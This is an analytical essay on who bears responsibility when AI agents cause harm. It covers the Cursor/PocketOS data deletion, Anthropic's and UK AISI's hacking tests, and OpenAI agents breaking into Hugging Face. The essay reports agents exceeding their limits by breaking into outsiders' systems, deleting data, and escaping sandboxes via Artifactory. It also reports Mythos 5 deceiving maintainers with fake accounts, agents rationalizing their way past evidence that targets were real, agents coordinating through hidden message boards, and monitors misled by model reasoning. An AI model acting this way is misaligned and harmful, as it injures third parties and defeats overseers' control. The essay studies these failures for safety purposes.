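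This arrangement makes some sense. Anysphere can't see which passwords a customer has left in old files or whether the customer keeps separate backups, and it could hardly insure every customer's database for the price of a subscription. The customer is better placed to remove old passwords and keep backups. But Anysphere can inspect the model and find out how often Cursor's guardrails fail, which the customer can't do. A cap of a few hundred dollars gives the company little financial reason to improve those guardrails, apart from the risk of losing customers. It is also uncomfortable that the company advertises guardrails in its documentation but makes safeguards the customer's job in its terms. The clauses apply only as far as the law permits, so a court might refuse to enforce some of them.

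The rental companies never agreed to Cursor's terms, so the cap doesn't bind them, and they could try to sue Anysphere for negligence or over a defective product. But the terms also contain an indemnity, which requires the customer to cover certain claims made against Anysphere, including those arising from the customer's misuse of Cursor or violation of the law. If a rental company sued and won, Anysphere could argue that PocketOS had misused Cursor and try to make PocketOS pay. The programmer in the invented example could face the same demand if the partner firm sued the maker of the harness.

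### The moral crumple zone

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a human who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. A car's crumple zone gives way to protect the people inside, but Elish argues that a moral crumple zone protects the technology and the companies behind it at the human's expense.

Crane fits the description in some respects. He was monitoring the agent when it deleted the data but could do nothing about it, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. The deletion took nine seconds, which is hardly enough time to notice a bad command, let alone cancel it. Cooper nevertheless called the agent a "rogue customer AI" that had been "granted" a token with full permissions, wording that focuses on the customer's role. The AI Incident Database, a public catalog of AI failures, lists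 Crane as a deployer of the system. Cursor's terms assign the risk to the customer in advance, doing by contract what Elish described as a social habit.

The obvious reply is that PocketOS granted the access by creating the token and keeping it where the agent could read it. It also relied on Railway for its recent backups. IANS Research quotes a comment that the scariest detail was the agent's authorization to make the deletion, not the deletion itself. Crane accepted part of this. PC Gamer's *Here we go again* reproduces his reply to a critic: "Our mistake was having a production key on our computer." But he also asked whether it is your fault when the airbags you paid for don't deploy because they don't exist.

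The airbag comparison supports a claim against Cursor if its advertised guardrails were missing or didn't work. It is less helpful with the token, because a driver who causes a crash can complain about a missing airbag and still be responsible for the crash.

Elish's idea therefore describes the nine seconds well, since Crane had almost no control while the agent was running, but it describes the preceding weeks badly, since PocketOS could have removed the token from its files or kept a recent copy of the database somewhere else. PocketOS is less to blame for the token, because Crane believed it could only manage web addresses and Railway admits that its setup process was unclear. The lack of a separate backup is harder to excuse, since Railway had documented what would happen if someone wiped the volume. PocketOS deserves a substantial share of the blame for that, though Railway probably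 deserves more for leaving the API without a delay after a customer had already lost a database because of it. The rental companies had chosen neither the agent nor the hosting company and could not have prevented any of this.

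## Claude's attacks on real systems in Anthropic's cyber tests

The PocketOS agent did its damage within a few steps of hitting an error. In the first seven months of 2026, several Claude models broke into real organizations' systems during much longer runs, each lasting roughly 10 to 34 hours. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers seven of these runs, which the company groups into four incidents.

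All seven were capture-the-flag exercises, a common test of hacking skill. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into a target computer to retrieve hidden information, the flag. So the operator, Anthropic, wanted the agent to attack something, and the dispute is over who should be held responsible for the agent's choice of target.

### The agent that couldn't quit

The oldest incident is the closest to the programmer's case, because the agent had a task it couldn't complete and no working way to stop. In January 2026, Anthropic gave a capture-the-flag task to a version of Claude Opus 4.6 saved partway through training. The model accidentally cut off its target by giving it a network address that clashed with another machine's. After that, no permitted action could produce the flag. The model recognized this and tried to abort the task with a command, but the command failed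 because Anthropic's evaluation harness was misconfigured. The model tried to give up seven more times before the run ended.

The model also kept working after it failed to reach the target by permitted means. It found an open route to the internet and a machine belonging to an outside organization. A file on that machine contained a password that gave the model administrator access. It then collected more credentials, changed the settings to make the machine easier to get into, and read one person's private information. The run ended when the model had used up its budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models process, so the budget worked as designed but did not protect anyone.

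If the abort command had worked, the run would have ended before the model reached anyone else's machine, so the fault in the harness was a cause of the break-in. Anthropic didn't rerun this transcript with a working command, but it ran a similar test on an unreleased research model whose target had also gone offline. Researchers added an instruction that the model could end the task without penalty if a failure in the environment had made it impossible. When they reran the transcript from the point where the model discovered the target was offline, it gave up within four turns every time. It gave up within ten turns only 40% of the time when they started from a later point, where it had begun to question whether the internet it could reach was real. The option to stop seems to work best before the agent has started looking for a way around the problem.

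Still, the broken command explains only why the run continued. An agent that can't end its run can keep saying the task is impossible until the budget runs out, which wastes money but harms no one. This agent never questioned in its written reasoning whether it had permission to attack the new machines. In about 1% of its reasoning passages, it raised the possibility that the machines belonged to someone unconnected with the exercise.

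Anthropic is less worried about this incident than about the other three, largely because the model tried to quit. That is a sensible view of the model, but the model's attempts to quit also make the harness designer more to blame. If a manager ignored a worker's eight requests to abandon an impossible job, the manager would deserve more of the blame for what happened next and the worker less.

### What Irregular controlled and what Anthropic controlled

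In all four incidents, Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it was in a simulation with no internet access, which was untrue. Anthropic didn't say which systems were off limits. It also ran the models without the safeguards that normally block hacking, as developers usually do when measuring what a model can do.

Irregular, which built the test environments, was responsible for the open internet connection. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, it acknowledges that it made internet access available unintentionally. But Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes the error to a misunderstanding that involved both companies, and neither has explained what it believed about the connection. Irregular also chose a fictional company name that matched a real web domain, and its background check missed the match.

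The prompt came from Anthropic. Irregular points out that in one test the attacking model's instructions included the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. That is compatible with Anthropic's admission that it set no limits on where to look, because an agent can know where the target should be without knowing that everything else is forbidden.

Falsely stating that there was no internet access probably did more harm than saying nothing. An agent told this may conclude that a real website is fake when the site responds. An instruction not to use the internet would have applied whether or not the connection was open. For this reason, Anthropic now asks its partners to phrase limits as instructions, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Partners must also state which targets and actions are in scope, confirm that each challenge can be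 solved, and monitor runs so they can end any that go out of scope. The solvability check would have been useful for the research model, because its target machine was set to run for only 24 hours and some runs lasted longer.

Switching off the safeguards is easier to defend, because no such test could run with the hacking filters on. Anthropic found that these filters would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth almost immediately, since the prompts openly described an attack. But with the filters off, outsiders were protected only by the isolation of the test environment, which neither company had verified.

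Neither company was watching closely. Anthropic generally checked only a sample of test transcripts, after the runs had finished. It found three of the incidents in July, when OpenAI's disclosure about Hugging Face prompted it to search 141,006 runs. That search missed a batch of transcripts, including the one from the January break-in. Anthropic found that break-in only after it began assembling material for an outside review in August. The two victims it had managed to reach by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

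The same flaw also led a model from OpenAI to attack a real website. In a test run by Irregular, the model exploited a site that shared the fictional target's name, then found and used credentials to operate it, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed on August 4. OpenAI's model had also been told that it had no internet access. Irregular says that a few of its customers' models were involved in the incident with this domain. While attacking a site with the fictional target's name, Claude Opus 4.7 found accounts such as "ctf@example.com", which Anthropic suspects other AI agents had left behind.

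When models from two companies make the same mistake in the same environment, the environment is a large part of the explanation. Irregular even argues that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model, since the site lacked common security measures and most leading models could have broken into it. But poor security doesn't explain why the models tried to break in. The harm also required the open connection, but even with it, Irregular says, the models stayed inside the simulation in the vast majority of runs of this test.

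Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. It should still expect such rare failures to happen, because it runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release, often within two or three days. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, but Anthropic says each of its first three incidents involved a different one. A badly chosen company name is an understandable mistake, but an open connection in several scenarios would suggest that nobody was routinely checking the network.

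### How three models treated the evidence

Anthropic blames two faults in its models: recklessness in pursuing a task, and biased reasoning, which means interpreting evidence selectively in ways that justify carrying on. It investigated them mainly by reading what the models did and the reasoning they wrote. It also used resampling to test what had caused a particular action. Researchers stopped a transcript at that action, edited the evidence in it, and reran the model from there many times. If changing a piece of evidence changes what the model does, that evidence probably mattered. Unlike the confession at PocketOS, the result doesn't depend on the model's own account of its reasons. But Anthropic is less certain about resampling than about the models' written reasoning, because the results are sensitive to how researchers set up the experiment. The edited transcript also still contains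 everything the model had already done, and in the longer reruns another Claude model made up the responses from the outside world.

Claude Mythos 5 worries Anthropic most. It decided to win its exercise by publishing a malicious software package on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed, and waiting for the fictional company to install it. Early on, it reasoned that doing this on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated and spent most of the run trying to open an account, at one point looking for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. It eventually opened the account and published the package, which 15 outside systems installed before PyPI removed it within the hour. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security companies checking new packages for malware.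 One of them leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter that company's live database.

After more than 1,800 actions, Claude Opus 4.7 still hadn't found the flag in its intended target, so it searched more widely and found the real company with nearly the same name. It recognized that the site and its users were real, but wrongly assumed the company was part of the exercise. It downloaded user records and deleted an account. The same company was also attacked in three other runs of the test.

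After its target shut down, the research model spent about 50,000 tokens considering whether the internet was real. It decided it was inside a sealed replica, searched nearby addresses for the flag and broke into an outside organization's systems. Later it recognized a real company's name, declared the company out of scope and stopped.

The table shows what happened when researchers edited the three transcripts.

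| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Went ahead with the package plan about 45% of the time, much as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route; in 22% of reruns, looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | A registration record showing a years-old business | Acted against the site 67% of the time, compared with 69% before |
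| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | Acted against it 23% of the time, mostly just reading |
| Opus 4.7 | A note from the operator prohibiting access | Never acted against it |
| Research model | None, rerun from where it had stopped | Stopped within ten actions 5.5% of the time |
| Research model | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | Always stopped |

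The result for Mythos 5 is the strongest evidence of recklessness. Adding signs that the target was real raised the share of reruns in which the model acknowledged that it might be real from about 11% to 88%. If a sincere belief in the simulation had been the main reason for the attack, weakening that belief should have made the attack less common, but it didn't. In one rerun, the model wrote that the package index looked real or like a very complete simulation, then added "proceeding regardless".

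The evidence of biased reasoning is harder to interpret because it can't fully separate the model's bias from its trust in Anthropic's false assurance that there was no internet access. When researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly said so for only 1%. Some of that gap could be bias, but the fresh copies hadn't seen the assurance. A person who had received the same assurance from an employer would also be slower to conclude that a website was real.

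The model's answers to questions partway through the run reflect worse on it. Soon after committing to the plan, it acknowledged possible real-world effects in about 88% of its answers, but by action 250 it did so in only about 15%, even as evidence grew that the internet was real. When it conceded some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the concession 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. It was also twice as likely to admit possible harm in a note that it thought its operators wouldn't read. Anthropic's tools for examining the model's internal activity gave weak hints of unspoken doubt, but the company found no evidence that the model was knowingly dishonest.

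Permission affected Opus 4.7's behavior more than whether the company was real. One sentence about permission in the prompt stopped the attack in every rerun, so Anthropic, which wrote the prompt, bears more of the responsibility. But the model should have raised the question of permission itself. In reruns, it questioned who owned the site or whether it had authorization only 1.5% of the time. When researchers asked who had granted the authorization, it always acknowledged that it had none.

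The research model's decision to stop looks less impressive after the reruns. Anthropic points out that a small chance of stopping can add up over a long run. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have about a 43% chance of stopping within a hundred. But if whatever kept it going at one point also kept it going at the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth. Even in the first case, a hundred actions would give the model plenty of time to do more damage.

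### How long a reminder lasts

In July, Anthropic thought Claude would probably never have gone onto the internet if the prompt had clearly stated what was in scope. A later experiment gives some reason to doubt this. Researchers inserted a message telling Mythos 5 to interact only with the systems named in its task. Without such a reminder, the model never stopped. It stopped 90% of the time when the message was the last thing it had received, 55% when one turn of its own activity came in between, and 40% when three turns did. Anthropic calls this a momentum effect and found the same pattern in the Opus 4.7 and research-model transcripts.

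The researchers added these reminders when the model was already close to a harmful action. A limit in the opening prompt might have prevented it from forming the plan, so the experiment doesn't prove that stating the scope at the start would have failed. But it suggests that a harness designer shouldn't rely on one opening sentence to keep an agent within scope for 30 hours. The harness could repeat the limit before each risky action or, better, block connections outside the scope.

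A monitor that reads a model's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested a monitoring system on the Mythos 5 transcript, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's talk of a simulation led the monitor to treat the activity as allowed. When researchers removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, actions and results, the rate rose to about 50%. The monitor failed even though Anthropic found no sign that Mythos 5 was trying to hide anything.

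### Whether newer models would do the same

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the exercise that also drew on the UK AI Security Institute's test of Mythos 5. No model could reach the target within the stated scope. Anthropic counted a run as severely harmful if the model did something such as faking an identity, planting malicious software, deceiving a person or breaking into a third party's system. By this measure, 82% of Mythos 5's runs were severely harmful, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1, both newer models.

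That is a large improvement on Mythos 5, but not on every older model. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored 21% and 22%, even though versions of both had attacked real organizations. So the results are better evidence that Mythos 5 was an outlier than that models are steadily improving. The newer models did better in a separate set of coding tasks that they could complete only by testing or breaking the limits of their environment. Mythos 5 tried this about 60% of the time, Opus 5 tried it 15% of the time, and Mythos 5.1 never did.

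The percentages are poor estimates of how often agents do harm in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying to provoke bad behavior and nobody knows how often real users set tasks like these. Also, the newer models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly, that the environment was fake. A model that attacks a company it has correctly recognized as fake hasn't wronged anyone. But the models in the real incidents sometimes gave the same justification and were mistaken.

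Opus 5's behavior in reruns of the original transcripts also depended heavily on the situation. It declined every time to take the next step at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to publishing its package, but it almost always went ahead at the point where the research model had begun to approach its target's neighbors.

### The training Anthropic left out

Some of the responsibility goes back to the training of Mythos 5. Anthropic had prepared a few training tasks that a legitimate obstacle made impossible. The model earned a reward only if it accepted failure instead of trying to get around the obstacle. The agents in these incidents needed to accept failure in the same way.

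Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. The version without them did slightly worse on tests of its behavior, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. There was weak evidence that the tasks made models lazy, and employees found the version without them much more usable. Anthropic released that version. It now calls releasing it a mistake and no longer thinks the tasks were particularly responsible for the laziness.

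A later experiment supports that judgment. Researchers took a copy of the model from midway through its training and trained it on a broader set of such tasks. On a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, its average score for biased reasoning was about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. This shows that the model developer had a way to make this kind of behavior less likely. It doesn't prove that the extra training would have prevented the PyPI attack, and Anthropic hasn't found a single root cause.

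How much Anthropic is to blame depends on what it knew when it made the choice. With only a small difference in the test results to go on, the decision looks like an ordinary misjudgment. But Anthropic had reason to take even a weak warning seriously, because it was weighing usability against a model's willingness to accept failure and planned to run that model in hacking tests without the usual safeguards. A developer that made the same choice after these incidents would have much less of an excuse.

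Faulty training tasks may also have contributed. In some exercises with simulated websites, the intended solution wasn't available, and models tried to finish by fabricating data, guessing passwords or bypassing logins. Mythos 5 occasionally justified this by claiming that nothing was real. Such episodes made up only about 0.025% of its training and became less common over time, so the training probably didn't consistently reward the excuse.

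### How Anthropic's explanation changed

On July 30, Anthropic described the incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". In an alignment failure, the model itself behaves in ways its developer doesn't want. The company argued that the models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. It was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the most recent of the three, had stopped without being asked.

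A month later, Anthropic said the incidents reflected a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. In its September assessment, Anthropic also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said. It still maintains that the incidents wouldn't have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

The later explanation is better, partly because the July wording treated the harness and the model as rival explanations when the harm in these runs needed both. Either a sealed environment or a model that stopped when its task became impossible would have protected the victims. Anthropic can therefore be responsible for its model's behavior without Irregular being any less responsible for the network.

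Nearly all the evidence about the models' behavior still comes from Anthropic. The company has signed an agreement for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks and lets METR see transcripts and question employees about confidential matters. In October, *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported that METR researchers were getting the same kind of access to internal systems as staff.

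METR appears not to have published findings on the incidents by early December. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's account of its models' risks, but it was based solely on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. The change in Anthropic's position makes its account more believable, since a company has little to gain by finding fault with its own models. But Anthropic also chose which experiments to run. It has studied the January incident least, citing its late discovery and the model's age. In that incident, Anthropic's own harness kept the agent from quitting.

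## The UK AI Security Institute's test of July 2026

AISI, a public body that specializes in testing AI, gave its agents internet access on purpose, whereas the agents in Anthropic's own tests had it by mistake. AISI also wrote the prompt, configured the harness and ran the agents, so responsibility divides mainly between AISI and the companies that trained the models.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

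UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range, a simulated network for practicing attacks, with one it already used. Starting on July 25, it ran seven models on the two ranges 122 times. In 10 runs it found 19 unsanctioned actions, meaning actions on the live internet that went beyond what the institute had intended. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The remaining five models took none in 44 runs.

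Much of the trouble came from a single Mythos 5 run, which Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) describes from Anthropic's account. The agent first tried methods within the rules and failed. It then saw a machine in the range contacting GitHub and concluded that it could get in by planting malicious code in a GitHub project and waiting for the machine to download it. It picked a project owned by developers who had nothing to do with the test.

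Mythos 5 opened an account, proposed a change containing the malicious code, and posed as a human user in e-mails to the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. When an outside developer tested some of the code and warned that it was malicious, the agent used a second fake account to vouch for the change. Its reasoning, which Willison quotes from AISI's technical report, shows that it planned to delay the endorsement "so it reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that the agent passed off the problems as an "honest mistake" and tried to put the malicious code back while appearing to fix them. The agent kept pressing until it had used up its token budget, but the project never accepted the change. Anthropic called this "a severe form of dishonesty" and said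 it had not seen a model manipulate real people like this in any earlier incident or internal test.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm, though the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where the outside developer ran its code. The institute admits that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance. Neither AISI nor Anthropic can take much credit for that vigilance, because it came from strangers who didn't know about the test.

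The agents also affected one another. One left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access token that another company's agent had left in public. The model also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet, in a setup that didn't work. So the decisions to go out of bounds in the ten runs weren't all independent. An operator that runs many agents on an open network has to consider what each one leaves there that later agents could use.

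### What the prompt allowed and ruled out

AISI asked the agent to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Its prompt identified the networks the agent could attack and several systems that were out of scope. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reprints a summary of the task from the worst run, which lists the agent's own network, a support network and a logging server marked "DO NOT TOUCH" as out of scope. These were all parts of the test setup, and the list didn't mention people or companies elsewhere. AISI had turned on internet access partly so that agents could download tools, but it didn't tell them how they could and couldn't use it.

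The general instructions included "Don't give up if your first approach doesn't work". The only way they described to end the run was to submit the correct flag, and they prohibited submitting guesses. They therefore didn't cover what the agent should do if it ran out of permitted options.

In some runs, AISI accidentally made this worse by telling the agent that a network it needed for the intended solution was off limits, so the task looked impossible within the rules. According to a reader's comment on Bruce Schneier's blog, the new range sometimes ran with the old range's instructions. The worst run had this fault, and Anthropic judged that success there was "very difficult, if not impossible". AISI thinks that nearly impossible tasks push models toward breaking rules. But it notes that agents also went out of bounds in some runs with correct instructions, so the faulty prompt can't be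 the whole explanation.

After reading the published prompt, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes rather than broken rules, like a genie granting a wish. That is fair with regard to the maintainers, since no written rule covered them, but it isn't true of every run. According to XenoSpectrum, Mythos 5 tried to attack the prohibited route in 7 of the 10 runs in which it received the faulty instructions. This harmed no outsider, because the route was inside the range and AISI had meant to allow it. But the agent had no way of knowing that, so these runs are evidence that it would break a written rule that kept it from reaching the flag.

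### The limits AISI left to the model

AISI ran the agents in virtual machines that isolated them from its other systems, but everyone else on the internet had to rely on the model's restraint. Willison was surprised to find no network sandboxing at all. Given this and the fact that the safety filters were also off, he thought the attacks were entirely to be expected.

AISI says it already had finer controls on network access in all its other evaluations, which makes their absence here harder to excuse than if the precaution had been unfamiliar. It says it had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved. Careful organizations often go wrong this way. Knight similarly failed to test an old function after changing the code around it.

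The institute also says it hadn't been clear that models with alignment training needed to be told not to deceive people. In effect, it was relying on the developers to have trained them not to. This is somewhat reasonable, since someone who hires a locksmith to test the office locks doesn't normally tell him not to con the neighbors. But AISI exists partly to find out whether models can be trusted in this way, so it had less reason than an ordinary customer to assume they could.

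AISI had switched off the developers' hacking filters for the same reason Anthropic did in its own tests. Anthropic says the safeguards on Claude Fable 5, a publicly released model, would have flagged the behavior immediately. Without them, AISI needed another way to notice trouble quickly. Its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system on July 28, and staff contained the activity within about an hour. The unsanctioned behavior had begun up to three days earlier.

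AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reported on October 1 that the institute had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations, and could resume most of its work. AISI had also promised to check that agents can solve each task by the intended route.

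### Replaying the attack with better information

On October 23, AISI and Anthropic each published an analysis of the model's behavior. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) introduces the study by Järviniemi and colleagues, who tested whether Mythos 5 would have behaved differently with more information about its target.

The researchers started from the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious change and replaced the agent's history with a summary, as harnesses do in long runs. They removed misleading words from the summary, such as "personas" for the real developers, and added up to 16 clarifications. These included statements that the agent was on the live internet, that the maintainer was outside the authorized targets, that the attack would affect real people and that it wouldn't lead to the flag. The model then continued for up to 50 turns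 while a simulator made up the results of its actions. The researchers ran this 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to all 16.

Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs with every clarification in place. The researchers counted preparing a harmful action as continuing, so it did not necessarily complete an attack in each run. They then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", with instructions to leave the maintainers alone and undo what the agent had already done to them. With this section, Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs.

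The researchers also stopped the run at the same point and asked the model directly about the attack. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But when they let it resume the task with the same information, it kept attacking. They suggest that its alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, but they can't check this without details of that training. A simpler possibility is that the model takes the harm into account only when asked about it. Across the models tested, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm.

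Having the agent question itself before each risky step may not be a reliable safeguard, because its answers became less reliable as the attack went on. Even with all 16 clarifications, Mythos 5 increasingly answered that the maintainer was fictional, though the new evidence didn't justify this. Another model reviewed what the agent had seen in those 25 runs and judged that the evidence counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and for a link in one.

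The reasons Mythos 5 gave were often poor. In 90% of its answers about whether the maintainer was real, it cited a file showing that the project used Claude for coding, which is just as likely in a real project. In 12% it cited the date, 2026, which was correct. The researchers listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one favored the conclusion that the maintainer was fictional. If the model had merely been confused, some of its mistakes should have supported the opposite conclusion.

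Anthropic's replays help to show when the attack could still have been prevented. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early in the run. The figure fell to 13% when researchers rewrote the model's earlier reasoning to acknowledge a risk to real people. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in only 2% of replays, and in 5% when the transcript showed it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suspects the model was affected by the same momentum that the company found in its own incidents.

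The two organizations reached similar conclusions, but they shared and discussed findings while they worked, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had investigated separately. Each had also contributed to the incident it was studying. AISI has said it is sharing transcripts with METR for an outside review.

### How other models did

Mythos 5 was the worst model in the replays, but others also continued. Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The seventh, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers instead asked whether the maintainer was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap between their answers and their actions.

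Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges. The agent had a specified target and began with notes on earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason that appeared in its reasoning when it didn't.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
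|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it expected the attack to be difficult, so it might attack where doing so is easier. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low because the model filled its available context before the end of most runs.

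Newer models weren't always better. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported that this model attacked outsiders more often than OpenAI's earlier models. But GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated, and it may behave differently when it believes they are real.

The newer Claude models improved greatly. Anthropic's replays of the AISI incident also showed improvement, with its newer models beginning the attack between 0% and 13% of the time. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks better alignment training may have contributed. AISI is more cautious, because the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that researchers were testing their alignment than Mythos 5, which raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs.

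AISI's caution seems right, and it affects how to judge Anthropic. If better training produced the improvement, there was a way to make Mythos 5 safer, and the remaining question is whether Anthropic should have found it sooner. If the newer models are mostly better at recognizing tests, the figures don't show that Anthropic has fixed the problem, and anyone who relies on them when giving an agent internet access takes a larger risk than the table suggests.

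### How far the replays decide between prompt and model

If the unclear prompt, rather than the model, was the main cause, telling the agent that the maintainer was a real outsider should have made it attack less. In the middle of the attack, this information made almost no difference. Sixteen clarifications didn't stop Mythos 5 once in 25 runs, and it could often state the relevant facts correctly when asked. A misunderstanding about who the maintainer was is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the agent attacked.

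The original runs also suggest a fault in the model. Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in about 3%, and the other five models in none. Weaker models may have lacked the skill to attack anyone, and the comparison would be unfair if Mythos 5 had received more than its share of the faulty prompts. But a bad prompt alone can't easily explain such a large difference.

Still, the wording mattered. The direct prohibition stopped most of the attacks that the clarifications had not. The clarifications may have been less effective partly because the clarified summary contradicted itself, describing the maintainer as out of scope but still listing the attack among the agent's next steps. The prohibition resolved that contradiction, and Mythos 5 usually complied with it.

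None of this directly tests a better prompt. The researchers put the prohibition into the agent's notes together with all 16 clarifications, so it isn't clear how well it would have worked alone. They acknowledge that such limits would normally come in the prompt. Anthropic's early edit changed the model's reasoning, so it shows what might have happened if Mythos 5 had noticed the danger itself. A more useful way to judge AISI as the prompt's author would be to rerun the whole task from the first turn with one sentence added to the prompt, forbidding any action against outsiders. The large effect of Anthropic's early edit gives some reason to think the added sentence would have helped.

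The replays therefore show that Mythos 5 had a fault, but not that the prompt was adequate. AISI's blame for an omission depends on what it left out. Only AISI could tell the agent which networks belonged to the test, so getting that wrong in some runs was plainly its mistake. But a developer can teach a model in advance not to deceive strangers, and no prompt author can list every kind of misconduct, so Anthropic bears more of the responsibility for a model that needed to be told not to deceive them.

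AISI was responsible for the open internet connection, whether Mythos 5 misread its instructions or ignored them. In either case, the model could not have e-mailed a stranger if AISI had blocked outside access, which AISI could have done without knowing anything about how Anthropic had trained it.

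## OpenAI's agents and the break-in at Hugging Face

UK AISI ran agents that other companies had trained, whereas OpenAI held nearly every role itself when its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. OpenAI therefore couldn't blame a customer's instructions or a supplier's model. The case still helps with dividing responsibility, because OpenAI could inspect every part of its system, and it found faults in the goal, the loop, the model and the harness.

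Much of the evidence comes from OpenAI's technical report, published on August 26. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published the same day, gives an outside view. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had exchanged. They took no payment, but OpenAI could remove confidential details from their report. Because there was so much material, they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, to read most of it. They warn that the model made mistakes and that its assessments of the agents may have been too lenient.

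### From a blocked spreadsheet to a break-in

OpenAI's agents downloaded software through JFrog's package server, Artifactory. Most of the agents had no internet access of their own, but Artifactory did.

| Date (2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| May 8 | During training, an agent without internet access received a spreadsheet task that depended on online files. It tried to get out through Artifactory and failed. |
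| May 12–13 | Agents began leaving one another notes on Artifactory, which became a message board. |
| May 26 | Agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory. Around then, an internal team noticed the message board and some forbidden internet access. |
| June 26–27 | Agents took administrator control of Artifactory during a hacking test. Staff traced an alert to the test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. |
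| July 4–6 | The agents' activity crashed Artifactory. OpenAI discovered the takeover and rebuilt the server. |
| July 7 | OpenAI restarted its hacking tests. |
| July 8 | Agents regained internet access and set up a new message board. |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face. |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken in. |
| July 19–20 | A new alert led OpenAI to stop the test and connect its agents to the break-in. |
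| July 21 | OpenAI disclosed its role. |

The agents used credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and exploited flaws in the company's software. With these, they ran commands on 41 of the company's servers and copied private data and code. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no sign of tampering with the site's public models and datasets.

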